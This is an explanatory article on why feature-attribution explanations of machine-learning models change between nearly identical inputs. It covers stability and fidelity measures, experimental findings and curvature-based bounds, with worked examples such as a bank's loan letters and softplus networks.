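# Stability of explanations for similar inputs, and how model curvature limits it

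## What a stable explanation is

Many of the machine-learning models that help decide who gets a loan or a diagnosis are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they produced a given output. An explanation method takes a model and a single input and returns a short account of what in the input drove the output. These explanations are stable if they are nearly identical for nearly identical inputs.

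Suppose a bank's model gives two applicants a score of 0.46, where a loan needs 0.50. Both are 41 years old. The first earns $52,000 a year and has $3,900 in a current account, while the second earns $52,100 and has $3,950. The bank writes to tell the first that a low balance counted most against the application, and the second that income did. Each letter may be right about its own case, but applicants who compare them won't know whether to save or look for better-paid work. An auditor who reads only one letter may also get the wrong idea of how the bank treats similar applicants.

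Stability matters because people apply an explanation to similar cases, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want explanations to have. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and whose bank advises her to add $10,000 to her balance. She might assume that anyone aged 30 to 35 with a similar salary and a small balance would get much the same advice. Neither group tested whether users make this assumption, but it is plausible. Advice that held for exactly one input would be of little use even to her, because she will be two years older by the time she has saved the money and her input will have changed.

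### The model and its curvature

The model f is a function that takes an input x (a list of features such as age, income and balance) and returns a number such as a score. The gradient of f at x is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. These slopes usually vary with x, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains their rates of change. For example, its entry for income and balance is the rate at which the slope for income changes as balance changes. Curvature is the size of this matrix, measured as the fastest rate at which the gradient changes over all directions in which the input could move.

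One feature is enough to see why this matters. Take

f(x) = (h/2)x²

whose slope at x is hx and whose curvature is h everywhere. The inputs −0.01 and 0.01 have the same output. If h is 2, their slopes are −0.02 and 0.02, and a reader could fairly conclude from either that the feature hardly matters. If h is 200, the slopes are −2 and 2, so that raising the feature pushes the output down at one input and up at the other. These are the two applicants in miniature, with equal scores and conflicting reasons, and yet both slopes are correct.

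### Six ways to explain a prediction

The best-known methods all produce local explanations, which describe how the model behaves at or around one input. Most are attributions, which give each feature a numerical importance score.

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. A feature with a steep slope at x counts as important there.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to x. Multiplying each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature from the baseline to x gives values that add up to the model's output at x minus its output at the baseline.

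SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input x, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients at the resulting points. This smoothing dampens gradients that occur only at isolated points.

LIME draws random variations of the input x, runs the model on each, and fits a simple substitute model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to x. When the substitute is linear, its coefficients are the attribution.

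SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. A feature's share is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over the sets of other features that might already be known.

A counterfactual explanation is another input that the model classifies differently, ideally the closest one, such as the same applicant with $14,000 in the account. It contains no importance numbers.

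*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as variants of the gradient. It treats SHAP separately because a gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x, while SHAP values also depend on the model's behaviour much further away.

### Measuring stability and fidelity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the demand for similar explanations of similar inputs into a number. Write E(x) for the explanation at x, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Their measure, the local Lipschitz ratio, is

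the largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance r of x.

The instability of an explanation at an input is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, over nearby inputs. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the same ratio over all pairs of inputs, near or far. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered only nearby inputs because we should not expect very distant inputs to share an explanation. If the explanation is the gradient of f(x) = (h/2)x², the ratio is h at every point, so the instability of the explanation equals the curvature of the model.

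Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer a measure without the division, which they call max-sensitivity:

the largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance r of x.

Max-sensitivity is the most that the explanation changes anywhere within distance r of the input. It can never exceed r times the local Lipschitz ratio, and in the running example it equals hr. The two measures can differ greatly where a model has kinks, as networks built from ReLU units do. For example, the function |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Two inputs at −0.001 and 0.001 therefore give a ratio of 2/0.002, or 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit as they approach zero, while max-sensitivity never rises above 2. This bound makes max-sensitivity easier to estimate, but Subhash and colleagues point out that an explanation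 with a low value can still jump abruptly, provided the jump is small.

Neither measure takes any notice of the model. An explanation could score well on both and be wrong about f, so a separate measure has to cover fidelity, the match between the explanation and the model's behaviour around the input. Yeh and colleagues define its opposite, infidelity, with the help of a random displacement u of the input:

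the mean, over u, of [ u·E(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − u) ) ]²

The measure is the average squared difference between the output change predicted from the explanation when the input moves by u and the change that actually occurs. For the gradient of (h/2)x², the predicted change is hxu, the actual change is hxu − (h/2)u², and the error before squaring is (h/2)u². When u is 0.1, this error is 0.01 if h is 2 and 1 if h is 200.

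An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes to the input are considered. Yeh and colleagues proved that for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is the explanation with the least infidelity, while a different choice of changes leads to the Shapley values that SHAP is based on. Calling an explanation unfaithful is therefore incomplete without saying which changes to the input it gets wrong.

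### Why stability alone is worth nothing

If a bank told every applicant that their income counted most, its explanations would be perfectly stable. The local Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity would both be exactly zero, whatever the model did, but applicants would learn nothing about the model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, max-sensitivity, because a constant explanation minimizes it even if it is nonsense.

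Infidelity catches the trick. Suppose that the constant explanation of f(x) = (h/2)x² is a slope c, and that the displacements are steps of size s, up or down with equal probability. The infidelity is then

s²(c − hx)² + h²s⁴/4

and its first term grows as the true slope hx moves away from c. Theorists who study the limits of stability have to exclude the constant explanation by hand, because it would satisfy nearly any stability requirement that they wrote down. The impossibility results in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), for example, assume a "non-triviality" condition under which the explanation must respond to what the model does.

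So low sensitivity counts in an explanation's favour only when its infidelity is low too. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) would not accept even this as a general rule. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they argue that the value of stability is a hypothesis to be tested for each task with the people who do it.

### The explanation class

The second term of that formula, h²s⁴/4, does not contain c, so it remains even when c is the correct slope, because no straight line follows a parabola over an interval. How faithful an explanation can be thus depends on its explanation class, the set of forms it is allowed to take. Gradients and LIME's linear substitutes belong to the class of straight-line approximations. Other classes include rules with at most three conditions and quadratic formulas.

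A class of explanations is limited, relative to a given model, if the model behaves in ways that no member of the class can match. Straight lines are limited for any curved model. For the parabola, a line's slope has to change from one input to the next for the line to stay as accurate as a line can be. Quadratic formulas are not limited for this model, because (h/2)x² is exact everywhere and so gives a constant explanation with no infidelity. Whether an explanation must be unstable therefore depends partly on what it is allowed to contain. Keeping the class small makes explanations easier to understand. A model with 100 features has 100 slopes at each input but 5,050 distinct second derivatives, which few of the bank's applicants would find useful.

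### Other changes that go by the same name

In all these definitions, the input changes while the model and the method stay fixed. Researchers also use "stability" when something else changes.

One such thing is the model, which changes whenever its owner retrains it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared the heat maps that explained the predictions of three chest X-ray image classifiers before and after further training. It used only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times, and measured the overlap between the highlighted regions from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (identical regions). With a heat-map method called LayerCAM, the InceptionV3 network was more stable than DenseNet201, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699. With another method, Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable, at 0.690 against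 0.643. Two methods and three networks make a small sample, but a single reversal is enough to show that one method is not enough to judge a model's stability.

Explanations can also change by chance. LIME varies the input randomly, so two runs on the same applicant and model can disagree. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which compared several methods over repeated runs, attributes LIME's poor consistency to this randomness. Taking more samples or fixing the random seed makes the runs agree better, but fixing the seed only hides the dependence on chance.

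Users also have to choose settings, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the amount of noise in SmoothGrad or the size of LIME's neighbourhood. Different choices can give different explanations of the same prediction, and often there is no basis for calling one of them correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that LIME's neighbourhood has no stated meaning, so it is unclear which aspect of the explanation it should control. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 26.5% said they had not known how to set a method's parameters.

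*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability differently, in terms of the model's prediction rather than the explanation. An explanation that selects a few features is stable in this sense if adding more features to the selection does not change the prediction.

### Whose fault is the change?

The bank's two letters could differ for two reasons. The model's slopes may really differ between the two applicants, as the parabola's do on either side of zero when h is 200. In that case both letters are faithful, and any problem is with the model. Or the model may treat the applicants alike, and the explanation method may have picked up noise or used a badly chosen neighbourhood. Equal scores don't show which explanation is right, because the parabola also has equal outputs at −0.01 and 0.01, where its slopes differ.

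Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagined an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, where the noise matters for some images but not others. An engineer debugging the classifier will want the explanation to include the noisy pixels, even if that makes the explanation unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects will want only what the classifier uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the explanation may need to be more stable than the model for this second purpose.

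SHAP values can be stable only where the model is, as Günther and colleagues point out in their work on explanation cards. The values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so if none of them changes much between two inputs, the prediction cannot change much either. Conversely, *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives stability guarantees for SHAP and several other methods from the probability that the model is smooth around an input. But an explanation can also change faster than the model's output, and the usual measures cannot then distinguish a change that reflects the model's curvature from an artefact. Some newer variants, reviewed in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal representations.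 This partly accounts for the model's behaviour, but the model can still have opposite slopes at two inputs with equal outputs.

The question, then, is when an explanation must change because the model does, and when the change is the method's own fault.

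## How stability is measured and how unstable explanations are

For most explanation methods, researchers cannot calculate the local Lipschitz ratio exactly, because there are infinitely many nearby inputs to check. Instead, they test a limited number of neighbours and report the largest ratio they find.

### Estimating the ratio

The estimate for an input x takes five steps:

1. Explain x.
2. Pick a neighbour x′ within the allowed distance.
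3. Explain x′ with the same method and settings.
4. Divide the length of the change in the explanation by the distance between x and x′.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and keep the largest ratio.

Suppose that income and balance have attributions of 0.30 and 0.10 at x, and of 0.10 and 0.30 at a neighbour 0.05 away. The explanation changes by about 0.283, so the ratio of change to distance is 5.7. If two more neighbours give ratios of 2.1 and 9.4, the estimate is the largest of the three, 9.4.

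Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for neighbours with Bayesian optimisation, in which each new point is chosen using the ratios found so far, rather than with the simplest method, random selection. They let each feature move by up to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. Any such search can miss the worst neighbour, so the result is a lower bound on the true ratio, and a method given fewer evaluations faces an easier test. The problem is worse for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a few dozen random perturbations explore very few of the directions in which it could change.

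Random variation between runs can also raise the estimate. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.05, and the neighbour is 0.001 away, the ratio will be about 50 even for a linear model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical from run to run, while LIME's ranking of the features was less reliable than SHAP's for every input. Part of a high ratio for LIME may therefore be sampling noise, which can be checked by explaining x itself several times.

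The choice of neighbours also depends on the data. COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, includes categorical features such as the type of criminal charge, which can't be changed by a small amount, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only real cases from the test set that lay close together. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which explains models that detect intrusions into computer networks, perturbs nine continuous traffic statistics on a scale of 1% of each one's interquartile range and leaves binary features unchanged. It accepts a neighbour only if the model predicts the same class with similar confidence, then checks how many of the five most important features stay the same.

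### What the first measurements found

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on a toy problem with two features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. The researchers then used both methods to explain random forests on standard tabular datasets, and found almost identical inputs with clearly different explanations.

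They then compared seven methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. A little random noise barely changed the probability that the network gave to the right digit. The explanations changed much more, especially for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how far the score drops. When they searched for the worst neighbour, every method did badly and LIME did worst. LIME had the smaller search budget, so the budget cannot explain this result, but sampling noise might explain some of it. Overall, methods that query the model at perturbed inputs were less stable than methods that use its gradients.

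In their most striking example, a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look entirely different. They ran the search on only a few photographs because it took too much computation to repeat over a whole dataset.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already tested a larger set of 512 photographs, all classified correctly by a network called SqueezeNet. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and the labels stayed the same. They then compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change, using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes importance scores backwards through the network. The average overlap was below 30% for all three methods.

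That overlap is far more than the roughly 2% that two random selections from about 50,000 pixels would share, but it is low for pictures that look the same. It may also overstate how different the maps look, since a highlighted region that shifts by a few pixels loses much of its overlap. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise changed local pockets of importance but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Perturbations designed to change the explanation had a much larger effect.

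Explanations that consist of training examples changed less. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. When random noise of about the same size was added to the input, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the original.

### Correct explanations with a high ratio

A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is at one exact input. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps did this correctly both before and after the noise, and that they differed because the network's sensitivity had changed. They therefore did not conclude that the methods were broken.

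A decision tree illustrates the same point without calculus. In an example from *ExSum* (2022), the tree first splits on whether one feature is above or below a threshold near 3, so inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches. The branches may use different features. If a correct explanation gives all the weight to income on one side and all of it to balance on the other, it moves by √2 over a distance of 0.02, a ratio of about 71. Lowering the ratio would require describing at least one branch wrongly. Random forests average many such trees, so some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured in 2018 may have been of this kind, though their experiment could not show how much.

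Counterfactual explanations have the same difficulty. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) sketches three inputs that lie close together but have very different nearest counterfactuals. Two of them differ because they are near different stretches of the decision boundary, as when one applicant's shortest route to a loan is a higher balance and another's is a higher income. Another pair differs because the classifier itself is erratic. The ratio is high in both cases, so the ratio alone does not show whether the explanation method is at fault. Laugel and colleagues concluded that stability still lacked a proper definition. It is especially unclear how much stability to expect from counterfactuals, which are meant to be as local as possible.

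### Allowing for the model's own change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to repair the ratio. They objected that it treats the model as a black box and assumes that the model behaves alike at inputs that are close together. Their own measures start from the relative change in the explanation, feature by feature:

‖ (E(x′) − E(x)) / E(x) ‖

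They divide this by one of three quantities and take the largest result over nearby inputs with the same predicted class:

- **Relative input stability** uses the relative change in the input.
- **Relative representation stability** uses the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer, on the grounds that a network can reach the same class by different internal routes.
- **Relative output stability** uses the change in the model's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities.

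High values mean instability, despite the names. A small minimum keeps the divisor away from zero.

If there is a limit on how fast the hidden layer changes with the input, relative input instability is at most a fixed multiple of relative representation instability, and Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar bound between representation and output instability. They tested six explanation methods and a random control on data about credit risk, bail and income, using 100 people from each dataset and 50 perturbed versions of each person's data. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average.

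Dividing by the change in output helps only when a change in the model's behaviour shows up in its output, as the parabola from the previous section illustrates. For f(x) = (h/2)x², a move from 1 to 1.1 changes both the input and the gradient by 10%, so relative input instability is 1 whatever the curvature h. The output changes by 0.105h, so the relative output measure is about 0.48 when h is 2 and 0.0048 when h is 200. The more sharply curved model is rated more stable because its output changes more. Between 0.01 and −0.01, the slope changes but the output does not, so the measure is as high as the minimum divisor allows.

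Another fix still measures the plain change in the explanation but uses a stricter definition of similar inputs. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) require a neighbour to be close to the original input and to have a similar raw score for the predicted class. They train a separate image generator for each input to produce such neighbours, and average the change in the explanation over them. Ordinary noise was a poor substitute for the generators. For one image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per value, and 85% when it was up to 0.06.

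To test the new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad version of each network. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the good version was 83.9% accurate and the bad one 56.9%. A standard sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable explanation method for the good network but the fourth most stable for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. The researchers take this as evidence that it separates the weaknesses of the explanation method from those of the network.

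There are reasons to doubt that. The measure does not correct for the size of the attributions, so a method that produces large numbers would tend to rank low for any network. In their examples, the raw score could differ by as much as 5, enough to change the odds of a class about 150-fold if the other scores stay the same. And as the parabola shows, even identical scores do not guarantee identical slopes.

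### Newer networks and conflicting rankings

The early experiments used networks that are small and old by today's standards. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured stability on six image classifiers, three of them transformers. They randomly perturbed each of 100 photographs 50 times, changing each input value by at most 0.1. The table gives their results for two common methods, where lower numbers mean greater stability.

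| Network | Lipschitz ratio, Integrated Gradients | Lipschitz ratio, SmoothGrad | Relative input measure, Integrated Gradients | Relative input measure, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.0307 | 0.0062 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.0108 | 0.0014 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.0352 | 0.0044 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 0.0122 | 0.0012 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 0.0146 | 0.0010 | 134.2 | 16.8 |
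| DeiT3 | 0.0167 | 0.0010 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

Explanations are still unstable in newer networks. A relative score of 30 means that a 1% change in the image comes with a change of about 30% in the explanation, for the worst neighbour found.

The two measures also rank the methods differently. By the Lipschitz ratio, SmoothGrad is between 5 and 17 times as stable as Integrated Gradients on every network. By the relative measure, it is three times worse on ResNet101, slightly worse on MobileNetV4, and roughly level on two others. Much of this difference comes from scale. If a method's attributions were all ten times smaller, a reader would learn the same thing from them, but the Lipschitz ratio would be ten times smaller while the relative measure stayed the same.

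Myana and colleagues' method is an extreme case because it spreads importance almost evenly over the pixels unless some slopes stand out. On ResNet101, its max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, but its relative score is only 28 times lower. The relative score is the fairer comparison, though the method's advantage there still comes partly from staying close to a uniform map. Myana and colleagues therefore also report fidelity, which is about as good as that of the best existing methods on tests that depend only on how an explanation ranks the pixels.

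The table also shows that, by the relative measure, EVA-02 has the least stable explanations of the six networks with Integrated Gradients but the second most stable with SmoothGrad. Choosing a network for the stability of its explanations therefore requires choosing an explanation method first.

Elangovan and Ting reached the same conclusion from the chest X-ray networks, although they changed the model rather than the input. The third network they compared, ResNet50V2, had the lowest overlap with both heat-map methods (0.519 and 0.383). For InceptionV3, the choice of method mattered most on images of COVID-19, where the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. They want companies that seek approval for medical AI to name the attribution method behind any claim about its explanations, and to validate the device again if they change the method. That seems sensible for similar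 inputs as well, because EVA-02's results differ so much between two methods.

### Stability when more features are revealed

"Stability" can also describe the prediction rather than the explanation. In this sense, an explanation is stable if revealing more of the input, beyond the features it selects, never changes the prediction. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a classifier only the quarter of a photograph that SHAP ranks highest, and it correctly predicts "goldfish". When they reveal one more small patch, it predicts "axolotl", so the explanation is unstable. An explanation that consists of the whole image is trivially stable. Because the number of possible additions is enormous, they also define weaker versions, which cover only small additions to the selected features or small removals from the full image.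 *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* relaxes the condition further, to the share of small additions that leave the prediction unchanged. For any model, 738 random samples are enough to estimate this "soft stability" to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. None of these measures shows whether a similar photograph would get a similar explanation.

### Instability as a warning about the prediction

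If unstable explanations often reflect the model, they might be a useful warning about it. In *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, which focuses on lending, Breeden (2025) argues that explanations are unstable where the model has little ability to predict, such as near a decision threshold or where data are sparse, and that useless forecasts don't need explaining. Breeden therefore recommends that lenders first check whether a forecast is good enough to use. If it is, a local linear explanation should be stable. If it isn't, Breeden recommends using a simpler model, such as logistic regression, for both the decision and the reasons for it.

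Breeden fitted straight-line approximations at random points on four artificial functions and measured how much the slopes of these lines varied within a small neighbourhood. The slopes varied more where a straight line fitted the function worse, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the variation and the logarithm of the misfit. Breeden also reports correlations above 0.99 between a "Lipschitz" measure of instability and the spread of the model's outputs under small perturbations. But this measure is the steepness of the model, not the rate at which its explanation changes, so a steep straight line would score as highly unstable even though its explanation is the same everywhere. Breeden's derivation also shows that steeper functions have more widely spread outputs, so a high correlation is expected.

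The correlation with misfit is more informative, but it does not establish that the forecasts are bad. The artificial functions had no repayment outcomes, so forecast accuracy could not be tested on them. Breeden's "uncertainty" is the error of a straight-line approximation to the model, and a sharply curved model can still be accurate. If the risk of default jumps when a borrower's debts pass a certain level, an accurate model has to bend there, and its explanations will be unstable at that point even though its predictions are good.

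It is also unclear how often lenders would see the problem. Breeden describes the test functions as extremely nonlinear compared with a typical credit model, and did not use public data on American mortgage defaults because they contained too little nonlinearity to be interesting. If a lender's model is nearly linear but its explanations are unstable, the lender should suspect the explanation method before the forecast.

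## How curvature makes an explanation change between nearby inputs

When the explanation is the model's gradient, its value at one input equals its value at a nearby input plus the change due to the model's curvature along the path between them.

### Curvature times distance

Imagine walking in a straight line from an input x to a neighbour x′. At every point of the walk, the Hessian H gives the rate at which the gradient ∇f changes in the direction of travel. Adding up these changes gives

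∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt

where t runs from 0 at x to 1 at x′. Let K be the largest curvature anywhere on the line. Each small step changes the gradient by at most K times the length of the step, so

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

The gradients at the two inputs differ by at most the curvature times the distance between the inputs. The parabola (h/2)x² reaches this limit because its curvature is h everywhere. Its slope changes by 0.02h between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01.

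If K is the largest curvature at any point within distance r of the input, the local Lipschitz ratio of the gradient is at most K, and its max-sensitivity is at most Kr. Yeh and colleagues derive the limit on max-sensitivity in an appendix, along with one on infidelity. For random displacements u of the input,

infidelity of the gradient ≤ (K²/2) × the mean of ‖u‖⁴

Predicting the change in output from the gradient assumes that the slope stays fixed as the input moves. The slope can change by up to K times the distance moved so far, so the prediction's error is at most K‖u‖²/2. The squared error is therefore at most K²‖u‖⁴/4, half the bound given by Yeh and colleagues. The parabola also reaches this tighter bound, since the infidelity of its correct slope is h²s⁴/4 for steps of size s.

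Low curvature therefore makes the gradient both stable and faithful, whereas a constant explanation is stable only because it does not depend on the model. But making the steps ten times longer raises the limit on the change in the gradient tenfold and the limit on infidelity 10,000-fold, so a gradient that describes small changes in income almost perfectly may be useless for large ones.

### Two inputs with equal outputs

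The softplus function is a smooth version of the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged:

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

The parameter β sets how sharply softplus bends at zero, and softplus approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its second derivative peaks at β/4 when x = 0.

The two-feature model f(x₁, x₂) = softplus_β(x₁) + softplus_β(x₂) has the same output at (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05) for every β, because the two inputs contain the same numbers in opposite order. The inputs are 0.141 apart.

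| | β = 100 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0.05, −0.05) | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.512, 0.488) |
| Gradient at (−0.05, 0.05) | (0.007, 0.993) | (0.488, 0.512) |
| Length of the change in the gradient | 1.395 | 0.035 |
| Curvature at either input | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Largest curvature on the line between them | 25 | 0.25 |
| Largest curvature times distance | 3.54 | 0.035 |

With β at 100, one explanation gives practically all the importance to x₁ and the other gives it to x₂, though both are correct. With β at 1, each slope changes by only 0.025, and both explanations give the features about equal importance.

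The curvature at the two inputs is a poor guide to how much the explanation changes between them, because the sharp bend lies between the inputs. With β at 100, the curvature at the inputs is only 0.66. Multiplying this by the distance gives an estimated change of 0.09, about a fifteenth of the real one. Using the bound requires finding the largest curvature in the whole neighbourhood, which can be as hard as searching directly for the nearby input whose explanation differs most.

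The features are nearly tied, so their ranking flips even when β is 1. If the slopes of two features differ by g, their order cannot change within a distance of g/(√2 K). Here that distance is 0.071, and the slopes are equal at exactly that point, halfway to the other input. A bank whose letters name only the most important factor could therefore send conflicting letters even if its model had almost no curvature. Mentioning that two factors were nearly tied would prevent the confusion.

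### Curvature relative to the gradient

Like the Lipschitz ratio, curvature depends on scale. If a bank multiplied all its scores by ten, K and the gradient would both be ten times larger. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, remove this effect of scale by dividing the curvature by the length of the gradient. Their normalised curvature is

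C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. They prove that if C is never more than δ, then for two inputs a distance r apart,

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ rδ e^(rδ)

The exponential appears because the gradient can grow as the input moves, and a larger gradient allows more curvature at the same δ. For example, the function e^(kx) has a normalised curvature of k everywhere (ignoring ε), and its slope grows by a factor of e^(kr) over a distance r.

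When rδ is small, the limit is close to r times C(x), an approximation that Srinivas and colleagues derive by treating the model as locally quadratic. In the softplus example with β at 1, the limit is 0.053, and the approximation and the true relative change are both 0.050. With β at 100, the true relative change is 1.40, but the limit is about 740, even when δ covers only the line between the inputs. The approximation is 0.09, which is below the true change, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

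Real networks reach this useless range after a tiny change in the input. Srinivas and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of about 271 for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They measured the curvature of the network's loss (its error on each image) and replaced the ReLUs with softplus at a β of 1,000 so that second derivatives would exist. At that average, rδ reaches 1 when r is 0.0037, a change of less than 0.0001 in each of the 3,072 input values if they all move equally. Since δ is a maximum, the guarantee becomes useless at an even smaller r. The approximation described typical behaviour better. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, the relative change in the gradient broadly followed the predicted trend.

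Normalising also made curvature measurements more consistent between training and test images. The standard network's Hessian was more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only about 2.5%. A developer who measured unnormalised curvature on the training data would badly underestimate it for new inputs.

But normalised curvature discards information that some readers need. For the parabola it is 1/|x| whatever the value of h, so it is the same when the slope goes from −0.02 to 0.02 as when it goes from −2 to 2, although in the first case the feature hardly matters at either input. This is not a problem for readers who only compare features with one another, but plain curvature is also needed to tell whether a feature matters at all.

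### Surfaces of equal output

In the softplus example, the output stays the same while the explanation changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attribute such cases to the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. This surface is like a contour line on a map, which joins points of equal height. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends.

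The principal curvatures measure this bending. With d features, the surface has d − 1 of them. Each is the rate at which the perpendicular turns as one moves along the surface in a particular direction. On a sphere of radius R they all equal 1/R, so a small sphere bends more sharply than a large one.

Dombrowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to a network with softplus units and two inputs, p and p₀, on the same surface:

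‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d_g(p, p₀) ≤ βC d_g(p, p₀)

- n(p) is the gradient at p divided by its length, which keeps the relative importance of the features but drops their overall size.
- λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on the part of the surface near p.
- d_g(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path from p to p₀ that stays on this part of the surface.
- β is the sharpness of the softplus units.
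- C is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on the smallest gradient in the neighbourhood.

The proof shows that the size of the Hessian is at most β times a number calculated from the weights. A principal curvature is the Hessian's effect along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so dividing the Hessian's limit by the smallest gradient length nearby gives the final limit. Principal curvature is essentially normalised curvature restricted to directions in which the output does not change, so λ_max is never larger than the largest normalised curvature (again ignoring ε). Where the network is almost flat, the gradient is tiny, so the limit is large and the theorem guarantees very little.

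The path length matters because two inputs can be close together but far apart along the surface. Two hikers at the same height on opposite sides of a narrow ridge may be a few metres apart, but their uphill directions are opposite, and the contour line between them runs all the way round the end of the ridge. The parabola is an extreme case because its inputs at −0.01 and 0.01 have equal outputs but no path of equal output joins them. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires a connected surface, but the simpler limit of curvature times distance does.

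In the softplus example, the gradient turns 89 degrees between the two inputs when β is 100 and less than 3 degrees when β is 1. As β grows further, the contour approaches three straight segments that run up from (0.05, −0.05) to (0.05, 0), diagonally to (0, 0.05), and left to (−0.05, 0.05). The gradient is constant along each segment and turns 45 degrees at each corner.

The corners, or kinks, of a ReLU network count as unbounded curvature because the gradient changes by a fixed amount over no distance. Softplus approaches this as β grows, because the total change in its slope is always 1 and a larger β packs that change into a shorter distance. The usual second derivative misses the kinks, so software that calculates the Hessian of a ReLU network will return zero at almost every input, which would wrongly suggest that the gradient is perfectly stable.

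Dombrowski and colleagues also tested how far explanations of real images could change. They used the image classifier VGG-16 and six explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance scores backwards through the network. For each method, they took 100 random images and found barely visible changes that made each image's explanation closely resemble the explanation of an unrelated image. For example, a photograph of a dog got nearly the same explanation as a photograph of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output vector typically moved by only about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

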